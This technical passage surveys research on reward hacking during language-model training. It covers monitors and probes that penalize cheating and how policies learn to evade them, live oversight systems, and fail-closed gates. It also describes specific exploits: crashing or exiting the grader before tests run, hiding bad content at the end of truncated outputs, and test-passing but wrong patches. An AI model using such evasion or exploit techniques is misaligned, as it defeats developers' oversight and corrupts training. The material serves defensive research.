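A monitor with more influence over the reward suppresses more cheating but also increases the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured this influence as the average size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward, over the first 20 steps. They varied it by changing the penalty size, the flagging threshold, and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score.

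When the monitor had more influence, there was much less cheating (a correlation of −0.65). There was also more drift in the probes, but that correlation was only −0.24, so the monitor's influence explains about 6% of the variation in drift. The evidence for the trade-off is therefore considerably stronger for the decrease in cheating than for the increase in drift.

The results are clearer for very weak and very strong penalties. Small or infrequent penalties didn't reduce cheating at all. Cheating still earned more reward than it lost to penalties, so the policy didn't need to evade the monitor. When the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs degenerated. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote useless answers that drew little or no penalty. Overall, only 12 of the 670 runs degenerated, two of them from a different cause.

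One run shows how a monitor can fail without any visible sign. The policy never cheated during the run, but the probe had a low threshold and flagged about 60% of answers at the start. Over 400 steps, the policy learned to avoid these false alarms and the flag rate fell almost to zero. The probe also got worse at detecting cheating. When the researchers tested it on known cheats, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. A developer who saw only the flag rate might have taken its fall as good news.

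Dropping flagged answers eliminated drift in the probe runs, although some policies still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start. It did not help with judges. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend dropping flagged answers when the monitor is a probe, and setting a low threshold that catches most cheats but also raises many false alarms. For judges, they recommend using a more capable model.

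They tested this advice, together with easier problems, on the other two tasks. In medical chat, the original probe hadn't reduced cheating. The improved setup cut it by 22 percentage points, to the level seen when training without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. This required a threshold so low that the probe flagged 48% of honest answers on held-out data. An improved judge reduced cheating about as much with no loss of performance.

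On the biography task, the improved judge cut cheating by 86 points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of cheats in testing but only about 30% of those that appeared as cheating took hold. Policies trained with the judge got 32% of their factual claims right, up from 11% without a monitor but still below the 49% for policies trained without the loophole.

### Did the policy learn to evade the probe, or to accept the cheat?

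Wong and colleagues interpret drift as learned evasion. In their runs, the policy first cheated in ways the probe already missed, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become common. The shift was largest at layer 22 of 36, the layer the probe read. There was a smaller shift at layer 18 and no comparable shift at the other three layers they checked. They conclude that an ordinary penalty is enough to teach a model to change its internal representations, even though the training algorithm has no direct access to the probe.

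A commenter on the earlier study, who had worked on similar experiments, proposes a different cause. On this account, training on cheating answers changes what the model treats as deceptive. A probe for deception then gives those answers lower scores because, to the model, they have become acceptable. The commenter ran follow-up tests with a 20-question quiz on whether the model endorsed overriding an evaluation:

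| Model | Change in probe score | Quiz answers endorsing the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 6 of 20 |
| Trained with no monitor | −0.17 | 10 of 20 |
| Trained against the probe | −0.25 | 14 of 20 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe-trained policy's answers | −0.27 | 12 of 20 |
| Fine-tuned on cheats the original model wrote when prompted | −0.13 | 10 of 20 |

The fourth row is the commenter's best evidence. A model trained to imitate the policy's answers, with no probe involved in its training, shifted as much as the policy did. The probe may still have contributed, since it had helped determine which cheats remained in those answers. The last row removes that influence, and about half of the effect remains.

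The commenter also explains the layer result by noting that the researchers had put the probe where the signal for deception was strongest, so a real change in what the model represents as deceptive should show up most there. The commenter also found a large shift at layer 27, which no probe had monitored.

A change of attitude alone doesn't explain the runs that drifted without cheating. In the run with constant false alarms, the policy had no cheats to learn from, yet its probe scores fell by about 0.2. The in-domain probe also drifted most on seeds where it had suppressed cheating. Pressure to lower the probe's score explains both results, but the evidence seems to fit a mixture of the two causes. Repeating the training with the penalized probe at a different layer would help separate them, because only drift from learned evasion should move with the probe.

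The commenter agrees that the probe loses power either way, but the cause affects what a developer should do. If the penalty teaches evasion, a monitor kept out of the reward should remain informative. If learning from cheats is enough to change the model, even a monitor that never affects the reward will get worse whenever training rewards cheating.

### Should the monitor be part of the reward?

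Every unmonitored run on the standard coding problems ended in cheating, and using a good enough monitor in the reward prevented much of it. But the developer may then lose the ability to see what the model is doing. Other experiments suggest that penalizing signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning can make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the cheating, and that this may happen even when the monitor reads only the final output.

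OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend adjusting graders to penalize models that try to exploit their training environment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But they say automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that this reasoning stays useful for monitoring. A separate live monitor should catch as much misconduct as possible, alert a person on call and pause the run if necessary.

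OpenAI has accidentally broken the rule against grading reasoning during training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the evidence made OpenAI less worried about those incidents. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning harder to monitor, and it kept the rule.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's live monitoring system. Probes check for suspicious internal activity, reviewer models then examine the reasoning and actions, and the system alerts human responders. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

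Using a monitor as an alarm still leaves some pressure to evade it, because a developer who abandons runs that set off the alarm is selecting for runs that don't. This selection is weak. As with best-of-n, choosing one run out of ten can make any given outcome at most ten times as likely. By contrast, a 400-step run in Wong and colleagues' experiments fed the monitor's verdict into the reward about 100,000 times. An alarm also lets the developer close the loophole that allowed the cheating, and Wong and colleagues stress that monitoring is no substitute for a well-designed environment.

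A monitor kept out of the reward can still become less informative. The judges that had no part in training lost almost as much accuracy as the one that did, and in the commenter's tests a probe became less effective on a policy trained without a monitor. A developer therefore has to keep checking a reserved monitor too. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates how well it can monitor its models during training and before deployment.

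A fixed set of known cheats is enough to reveal drift when the monitor is a probe, because the probe scores the current model's activations on them. A judge that reads only text will give those cheats the same scores however much the policy has changed, so testing it requires new outputs with trusted labels.

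## Can a gate be built to reject when it is unsure?

Many false accepts are doubtful cases, such as a score close to the threshold, an unfamiliar output or a check that crashed halfway. A fail-closed gate rejects all of these, while a *fail-open* gate accepts anything that doesn't clearly fail. The difference grows during training, because a policy rewarded for doubtful cases will produce more of them.

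### When the check breaks

Suppose a grading script sets the result to "pass" and changes it to "fail" if a test fails. If the program under test shuts down the whole process, the result stays at "pass", so crashing the grader is an exploit that works on every task. A fail-closed script starts from "fail" and changes the result to "pass" only once it has a record that every test ran and passed.

The same rule covers timeouts, verdicts the software can't read, and outputs too long for the judge. If the software cuts an overlong output to fit, the judge reads only the beginning, and the policy can learn to put the bad part at the end. A monitor passes an output by not flagging it, so a crashed monitor would pass everything unless the software required an explicit all-clear.

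In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied 419 exploits by AI agents on automated tests of their abilities. Of these, 106 began with one kind of weakness and ended with another. At least 34 of the 106 ended with fail-open handling, where a check treats a failure as a success. They also examined six standard ways to isolate a checker from the agent. Running the checker in a separate environment removed most exploit routes through several other kinds of weakness, but none of the six removed fail-open handling, which depends on how the checker interprets a result and not on who can reach the checker.

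Failing closed has a drawback even here, since a server outage would give good outputs zero reward. A developer can instead drop the affected outputs from the update, but only if the policy can't cause the breakdown.

### A stricter threshold

When a gate produces a graded score, the simplest way to reject doubtful cases is to raise the threshold, as Redwood did with its injury classifier. Setting the threshold from a sample of bad outputs can guarantee a limit on how often new ones pass. Suppose a developer collects 999 bad outputs and passes only outputs that score higher than all of them. A new bad output from the same distribution is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. It passes only if it ranks first, so its chance of passing is at most 1 in 1,000, averaged over possible sets of 999.

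Statisticians call this kind of method *conformal prediction*. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ranking argument to put an interval around each of a reward model's scores, so that the interval contains the true reward with a chosen probability. The proof assumes that the old and new outputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. Training breaks this assumption because the new outputs come from the updated policy, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

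Raising the threshold can even increase the share of bad outputs among those that pass, if the highest-scoring outputs are mostly bad. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among answers from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions, accuracy was 17.3% at the best number of samples, but with 512 samples only 1.7% of the top-scoring answers were correct. A threshold that passed roughly the top answer in 512 would therefore have passed almost only wrong answers.

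### Abstaining

A gate can also have a third verdict, "unsure". Research on *selective classification*, which *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) traces back to 1970, measures such a classifier by two numbers:

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr(\text{it gives a verdict}) \qquad \text{risk} = \Pr(\text{the verdict is wrong} \mid \text{it gives one})$$

Requiring more confidence lowers coverage. It also lowers risk if confidence is a good guide to correctness. Plotting risk at each level of coverage gives the *risk–coverage curve*, and a developer can pick a point on it where the risk is acceptable.

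Zheng and colleagues' tool for detecting cheating gives one such point. It gave a verdict on 126 of 144 agent runs (87.5% coverage), and 96% of those verdicts were right. The effect on training would depend on what happens to the other 18 runs:

| Treatment of unsure verdicts | Honest runs rejected | Cheating runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 3 of 84 | 10 of 60 |
| Fail-closed | 13 of 84 | 2 of 60 |

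Failing closed cuts the false-accept rate from 17% to 3% and raises the false-reject rate from 4% to 15%. Most of the cheating runs were replays of earlier exploits, so these rates don't apply to a policy that adapts to the tool.

The whole risk–coverage curve has the same limitation. It averages over a fixed set of outputs, and a policy that learns to write bad outputs that the gate confidently accepts can raise the risk at every level of coverage.

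One response is to keep collecting evidence. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts a gate's threshold during use and aims for a guarantee that holds at every moment, not only after a fixed number of samples. The controller also runs a verifier on outputs where the gate abstained, because otherwise it would gather no evidence about the thresholds it isn't using. If the verifier is impractical to run on all of them, the controller can check a random tenth. The guarantee remains valid, but the bound on the expected wait before a new threshold qualifies can grow up to tenfold. The method still needs a verifier that people trust more than the gate.

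### Rejecting unfamiliar outputs

Yu and colleagues tried to detect outputs on which a reward model's score is unreliable. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error $u(y)$ measures unfamiliarity. They then ranked answers by

$$r(y) - \lambda\,u(y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The result acts as a cautious estimate of the true reward, like the lower end of a confidence interval. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each method chose from 512 samples. GSM8K is grade-school math and MATH-500 is harder math, and the network had seen only answers to GSM8K questions.

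| Method of choice | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Score minus unfamiliarity | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Least unfamiliar answer | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three sets, but on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model altogether worked even better. Much of the gain on those two sets therefore came from giving less weight to an unreliable score.

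In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place and raised a short correct answer from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting the wrong format. Larger prediction networks matched the reward model's features more closely but gave lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well, which made those answers harder to detect.

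Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards and a fixed model, and they did not train the policy in their experiments. To use the method in training, a developer would have to choose what counts as familiar. If the detector learns only from the reference policy's outputs, it holds the policy near its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. If the developer keeps retraining it on the current policy's outputs, any trick the policy adopts becomes familiar.

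Neither choice helps when the text that the gate wrongly accepts is familiar from the start. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the sentence that earned a perfect score was an ordinary way to begin a solution. A long correct proof may be far less probable per word than such a stock phrase.

### Rejecting when scorers disagree

Another sign of doubt is disagreement among several reward models, which researchers call an *ensemble*. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

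$$R_{\text{worst}}(y) = \min_i R_i(y) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{var}}(y) = \text{mean}_i\,R_i(y) - \lambda\,\text{var}_i\,R_i(y)$$

If five models score an output 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, the mean is 1 and the variance is 4. The first rule gives −3, and the second gives −1 at $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best for best-of-n. If all five models score it 2, both rules give 2, whether or not the output is good.

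The first rule guarantees that the combined score doesn't overestimate an output if at least one model doesn't. This holds for any distribution of outputs, but the condition has to be true of whatever the policy writes later, and training favors outputs that every model overestimates.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on the same data with different random seeds. A model with 7 billion parameters supplied the true reward. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the true reward never fell with either cautious rule. Simple averaging failed when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

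Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules slowed the decline in true reward but stopped it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using real human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained language models with five random seeds. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners among 16 outputs more than half the time. Ensembles of separately pretrained models gave better results than single models or ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run.

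But all members of the ensemble shared some errors. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data.

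For pass/fail gates, the worst-case rule amounts to requiring a unanimous pass. This can achieve little when judges share errors, as with Zhou's three-judge panel, which still passed 65% of wrong answers after training. Unanimity can also reject more good outputs. If five gates each independently reject 5% of good outputs, together they reject 23%. If they all reject the same 5%, requiring unanimity rejects no additional good outputs, but if they also all pass the same bad outputs, it blocks no additional bad ones.

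### Training with uncertain rewards

Several newer methods build uncertainty into training. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a reward model scored four answers to a request for a brief tip. It gave a good answer 8 and a wordy, unusual one 20. The group mean was 9, so standard GRPO gave the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66. Pan and colleagues' method gives less weight to answers whose scores have wide uncertainty intervals. They report less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three preference datasets.

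*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where ensemble members disagree or human ratings vary widely. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes GARDO, a similar method for image generators, and credits it with reducing the exploitation of blind spots.

These methods all adjust graded rewards, so their results may not carry over to a gate. A pass/fail reward already prevents a bad output from outscoring a good one by 12 points, because the bad output can at most tie. An uncertainty rule could, however, make a gate reject doubtful passes.

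### Confident errors

No rule based on uncertainty stops a bad output that the gate passes with confidence, such as the empty sentence with its perfect score.

The formula for the gated optimum shows how much such a rule could help. In the running example, the gate misses 1% of bad outputs. Suppose it is unsure about 90% of those misses, and a fail-closed rule rejects them along with 25% of the good outputs. The ratio of bad to good outputs among those that pass then falls by a factor of 7.5. If a second reward favors bad outputs at $\Delta/\beta = 7$, the bad share of passing outputs falls from 55% to 14%. At $\Delta/\beta = 10$, it falls only from 96% to 77%.

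That is an improvement, but a somewhat stronger second reward cancels it. The nine-in-ten figure would also come from a test on outputs written before training. If confident misses are rare in that test but easy for the policy to learn, the rule will remove a smaller and smaller share of misses as training goes on.

### The price of rejecting good outputs

A gate that rejects a quarter of good outputs lowers the pass rate by a quarter if it makes no other errors. It also produces more groups in which every sample fails, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. The table assumes groups of eight, no false accepts, and good outputs rejected at random.

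| Good outputs | All eight fail, perfect gate | All eight fail, 25% of good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 94% |
| 10% | 43% | 54% |
| 25% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Drawing 11 samples per prompt instead of 8 makes up for the loss almost exactly. If the rejections are random, then, they only add some noise and increase the compute needed for sampling by about a third.

False rejects do more harm when a blind spot exists, because blind-spot outputs then receive a higher average reward than good ones, as in the earlier example with 10% false rejects. With 25% false rejects, most outputs at the optimum in the running example are bad whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.04.

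This doesn't happen if the gate always passes some kinds of good output and rejects others, because the policy can learn to write the kind that passes. For this reason, Egashira and colleagues' gate did almost no damage when it rejected correct answers containing a common formula marker. The damage is then limited to prompts whose only correct answers are unusual. If the gate rejects all of those answers, every output that passes is bad, however many are sampled. This is most likely on hard problems, where the verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 49% of correct answers.

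Rejections also matter once the policy has mastered a task. If all its outputs are good, a perfect gate passes everything and training stops changing the policy. A gate that rejects a quarter of them still passes some outputs and rejects others in 90% of groups, and every resulting update favors some good outputs over others. The effects roughly cancel out if the rejections are random, but if the gate rejects unusual answers, the updates keep moving the policy toward the usual ones. Yu and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier best-of-n method. It keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original one, which they say excludes better answers that are only slightly unusual.

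### Learning only from rejections

A developer can instead accept that passes are unreliable and give them no direct reward. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, consider gates whose rejections are much more trustworthy than their passes. A program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but a program that passes two tests may be wrong too. Their method, NOPO, adds a loss for each rejected output:

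$$\frac{2}{b}\ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{b}\right)$$

Minimizing this loss makes the rejected output less likely. The push is strongest while the output is at least as likely as under the reference policy, and it weakens as the output becomes rarer. At $b = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, it weakens slowly, so an output 22,000 times rarer than under the reference policy still gets 54% of the initial push.

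NOPO then multiplies the push by the share of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 outputs pass, each of the 12 rejected ones gets a quarter of the full push. If none pass, the group has no effect. Without this weight, groups where every output failed would have the most influence, even though nothing in them indicates where the lost probability should go.

Even when passes earn no reward, making rejected outputs less likely makes the others more likely, including false accepts, because probabilities sum to 1. Rewards of 0 for a pass and −1 for a fail give the same average gradient as rewards of 1 and 0, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change it. So at the start of training, before the push has begun to fade, NOPO's average update on any one prompt points in the direction that raises the pass rate, as an ordinary update does.

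The methods weight prompts differently. GRPO gives about equal weight to a prompt where 1 in 16 outputs passes and one where 15 in 16 pass. NOPO gives the first prompt a fifteenth of the weight of the second, which reduces the influence of hard prompts, where a lone pass is most likely to be false. It also avoids giving a large boost to any individual sampled false accept.

Xu and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on programming, logic and math problems. In programming, a handful of public tests served as the gate, and a fuller test suite measured true success. The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

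| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

NOPO greatly increased the range of problems the model could sometimes solve but barely improved its first attempts. GRPO did the opposite, even though about a fifth of the untrained model's passing programs were wrong. On LiveCodeBench, another programming set, NOPO's first attempts were slightly worse than the untrained model's. Making 16 attempts helps only if someone can pick out a correct one, which requires the reliable check that we assume is missing here.

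There is some evidence that NOPO reduces false accepts. On CodeContests, they fell from 20.7% to 16.6% of passes with NOPO and rose with GRPO. However, the main experiments tested the models on the same problems they had trained on, though training didn't use the fuller test results. On three other programming sets, the model trained on CodeContests solved an average of 29.5% of problems within 16 attempts with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO, compared with 23.7% before training. Xu and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used. They also had to stop some runs early, because training mainly on rejections can make a model's outputs increasingly random.

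NOPO needs a gate that catches many errors. In the math experiments, each model judged its own solutions and was told to pass a solution if the suspected error was ambiguous. This fail-open rule kept rejections reliable, with at least 95.8% of rejected solutions actually wrong, but the judge caught only 9% to 13% of wrong solutions. NOPO's advantage over GRPO nearly disappeared, with NOPO scoring 0.9 points higher on the smaller model and 0.5 points lower on the larger one.

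A fail-closed gate has the opposite problem. If 90% of a policy's outputs are good, and the gate rejects a quarter of the good ones along with all the bad ones, about 69% of its rejections are good outputs that NOPO would train the policy to avoid. A gate with a third verdict for unsure cases could avoid this if NOPO trained only on confident rejections. Xu and colleagues instead suggest using uncertainty to find passes reliable enough to reward, but leave that for future work.

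## What can be tested before training starts?

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measurements that may predict trouble better than a check's accuracy does. The first two, which don't need a policy, are how often the check prefers the worse of two outputs and whether its scores are too high or too low on average. The third, which needs a short pilot run, is how often every output in a group gets the same score. The researchers tried all three on a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly.

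### Explaining access decisions

The policy has to explain an access-control decision. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool requested, the user's role and any earlier violations. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute the decision for each one.

The program can therefore also work out which features settle a decision. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is a *minimal sufficient reason* if dropping any feature would break this. The policy writes a few sentences, and a program lists the features they cite. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall $R$ is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation covers. The true reward is

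$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that covers a whole minimal reason but cites eight features, only three of them relevant, has $P = 3/8$ and $R = 1$, so it earns 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven worse checks, each with one defect. To test the checks, they used templates to write explanations of 60 requests. Some explanations were accurate, some cited every feature, and some cited only irrelevant features. A check's *selection error* is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half. A perfect check has a selection error of 0, and choosing at random gives 0.5. A check's *bias* is its average score minus the average true reward, and a check with a positive bias is called *optimistic*.

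Qwen3-4B was trained against each check for 150 steps, in groups of eight. True reward on held-out rule sets started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two seeds.

| Check used as the reward | Selection error | Bias | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact true reward | 0 | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.67, 0.64 |
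| Recall only: extra features cost nothing | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.69 |
| Outcome only: is the decision word right? | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.71 |
| Noise: misreads 15% of features at random | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Coarse: can't tell some related features apart | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Outdated: one access rule is missing | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model lists the cited features | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.87 |

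The policy learned to cite more and more features under the sufficiency check, because a long enough list always determines the decision. In the first run, the check's average score reached 0.940 while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The outcome-only check failed differently. Nearly every explanation contained the right decision word, so the score reached 1.000 almost at once. All eight explanations in a group then earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy no learning signal. True reward ended at 0.714, close to where it began.

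Bias, unlike selection error, distinguishes the sufficiency check from random misreading of features. The check and the misreading reduced true reward by about the same amount in these runs. Both checks that led to padding were optimistic, while the noisy check was pessimistic and only weakened the training signal.

A check can also make many mistakes without doing harm. Deleting one access rule changed up to 10% of all decisions but hardly affected which explanation scored higher, and group-relative training depends mostly on that ranking.

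The language-model check shows that bias depends on the outputs used to measure it. It scored the policy's first explanations well above their true reward, and the researchers expected hacking. But it scored the template explanations slightly below their true reward, and the one run against it did no measurable harm.

### The ordering replicated, the size did not

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the loss of true reward, compared with training on the exact reward, as

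$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps on which rewards within the group differed. The fitted $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. They fitted it after the runs had finished and took $u$ from the complete runs. A developer would have to estimate $u$ from a pilot, which would have exposed the outcome-only check within a few steps.

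They then repeated the experiment in different software, with eight configurations and models from two developers. The sufficiency check lowered true reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. It did more damage than the outdated check wherever they ran both. Optimistic checks again had the larger $\beta$, although the interval for the ratio runs from 1.0 to 10.5. Most of the other checks were too close together to rank.

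The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency check caused a loss of 0.22 in the original runs but only 0.02 to 0.10 in the new ones. On the first new set of runs, the formula predicted losses of 0.31 for the sufficiency check and 0.39 for the outcome-only check, but the actual losses were 0.08 and 0.03. Neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference. The policy's starting skill mattered in one case, where a weakly prepared Phi-3.5-mini lost almost nothing under the sufficiency check but lost 0.09 after longer preparation.

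So these measurements can warn a developer about a check, but they can't predict how much true reward a model will lose by training against it. The evidence also comes from one kind of task and from models with about 4 billion parameters. A second test used 14 real access policies and found much the same selection errors. But the model could already do that task fairly well, and none of the damage was distinguishable from zero.

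### Selection error for a pass/fail gate

Most of these checks give graded scores. For a gate with false-accept rate $a$ and false-reject rate $b$, we can calculate the selection error directly. Take one good and one bad output at random. The gate prefers the bad one with probability $ab$ and ties with probability $a(1-b) + (1-a)b$, so

$$s = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\right] = \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{1-J}{2}$$

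For a pass/fail gate, selection error over all bad outputs contains the same information as Youden's index. In the running example, selection error is 0.5% over all bad outputs but 50% for the blind spot, so a developer should calculate it separately for each kind of bad output. The template explanations make this easy.

### Fuzzing the gate

Testing a check before training requires examples of each kind of bad output. *Fuzzing* is a standard way to test software by running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs to find failures. Ray (2026) applies it to reward checks in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*.

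Ray starts from tasks with known answers and generates outputs by rule. A math output may mention the right number and then give a different final answer. A tool call may have all the required fields but the wrong values, and a program may print the expected result instead of returning it. Each rule determines whether its output is correct, so nobody has to label them afterward.

A developer can run every output through two checks, the one under test and a stricter reference, and examine any output that the first accepts and the second rejects. Adding the strict rules one at a time also shows which ones matter. Ray's loosest math check accepted 100 of 120 wrong outputs. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 28, rejecting contradictory answers changed nothing, and a tighter numerical comparison eliminated the remaining 28.

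Ray had planted those bugs, so the rates don't describe real checkers. In a smaller test of open-source tools, a checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All ten contained the right number in the text but no marked final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the task requires the marker. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all the outputs, compared with 90% for math-verify.

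A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so it never tested their contents. A fuzzing report should therefore give the number of outputs the check evaluated and include correct outputs that ought to pass.

Even when the check evaluates everything, a clean result covers only the kinds of error someone thought to generate. The strict reference may also be wrong. Ray's outputs came from templates instead of a language model, so the results don't show which errors a policy would make.

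### Attacking the tests of SWE-bench Verified

A language model can look for errors that nobody has listed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software issues with tests that check whether a patch resolves them. The model was given the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and it proposed patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

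Such patches passed on 14 of 49 tasks, but on three of those the only passing patches were exact or near-exact copies of the developers' fix. The corrected figure for tasks where a wrong patch passes is therefore 11 of 49, or 22.4%. The first version of the paper counted all 14 and reported 28.6% (later work quotes 28.5%).

Rajan found the mistake by comparing each passing patch with the real fix and running both on extra inputs. The result depends heavily on the attacker:

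| Attacker | Tasks that pass a patch behaving differently from the real fix | Same, counting only inputs the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22% | 8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 58% | 22% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32% | 10% |

The last column is the more reliable indicator of wrong patches, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix on other inputs and still be valid. The last row is closest to training, where the policy doesn't see the fix.

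An attack shows what can pass the tests, which may be far from what a policy writes when it is trying to solve the task. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined patches that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote as ordinary attempts at SWE-bench Verified, and judged that 7.6% of those that passed violated the task's requirements.

### A procedure that starts from the policy

The policy's own outputs show which errors it already makes. A developer can combine the methods above into five steps:

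1. Draw many outputs per task from the reference policy.
2. Keep those that pass the gate.
3. Check them with a slower method that people trust.
4. Group the false accepts by what they have in common.
5. Rank the groups by how often the policy already produces them.

Zhang's audit of the untrained model covered the first three steps, using 16 programs per task. The share of false accepts on each task in the audit predicted what share of the rewarded programs would be false accepts during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The correlation was 0.81 and 0.70 in two other model families. The audit did not predict how much harm the false accepts would do.

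Sixteen programs per task were too few, though. Training later produced false accepts on 74 tasks that the audit had marked clean. On hard tasks, only a few of the 16 programs had passed, so there were few passing programs to check.

Looking at actual outputs also reveals errors that people don't anticipate. Yao and colleagues first had a language model write extra tests from the task description, the existing tests and the reference solution. These caught only 13% of the bad patches found by separately examining every passing patch. They then examined up to three patches per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, which caught 72%. However, only about half of the rejected patches were confirmed to be bad when examined individually.

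The trusted method needs testing as well. Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, and 62% of those tests failed on the developers' correct fix. In one set of repairs, a judge model marked seven of eight tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

Even careful audits can disagree widely. On DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing patches and Rajan rejected 0.9%. They studied different patches, but much of the gap seems to come from their different standards. In Rajan's sample, 542 passing patches (40%) differed from the reference solution on something the instructions specify, but model reviewers confirmed only 12 of them as wrong. A developer should therefore define what counts as bad before starting an audit.

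### A worked example

Suppose a developer draws 200 programs for each of 500 tasks. Of these 100,000 programs, 30,000 pass the gate, and the trusted check shows that 900 of those are wrong. The wrong programs fall into three groups, and the developer adapts each group's trick to all 500 tasks to see how often it passes.

| What the false accepts share | Number found | Pass rate on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
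| Ordinary bugs, different on each task | 640 | near 0% |
| Returns the example answer given in the prompt | 230 | 14% |
| Ends the process before the tests run | 30 | 95% |

The first group is the most common but the least likely to spread. By Li and colleagues' condition, a shared wrong answer tends to spread when its pass rate is above the policy's, which is 30% here. The third group, programs that end the process, is the rarest but the most dangerous because it passes 95% of the time. At a rate of one program in 3,300, the policy would produce one about every 13 steps if each step drew 256 programs. The second trick passes less than 30% of the time overall but could still spread on tasks the policy rarely solves.

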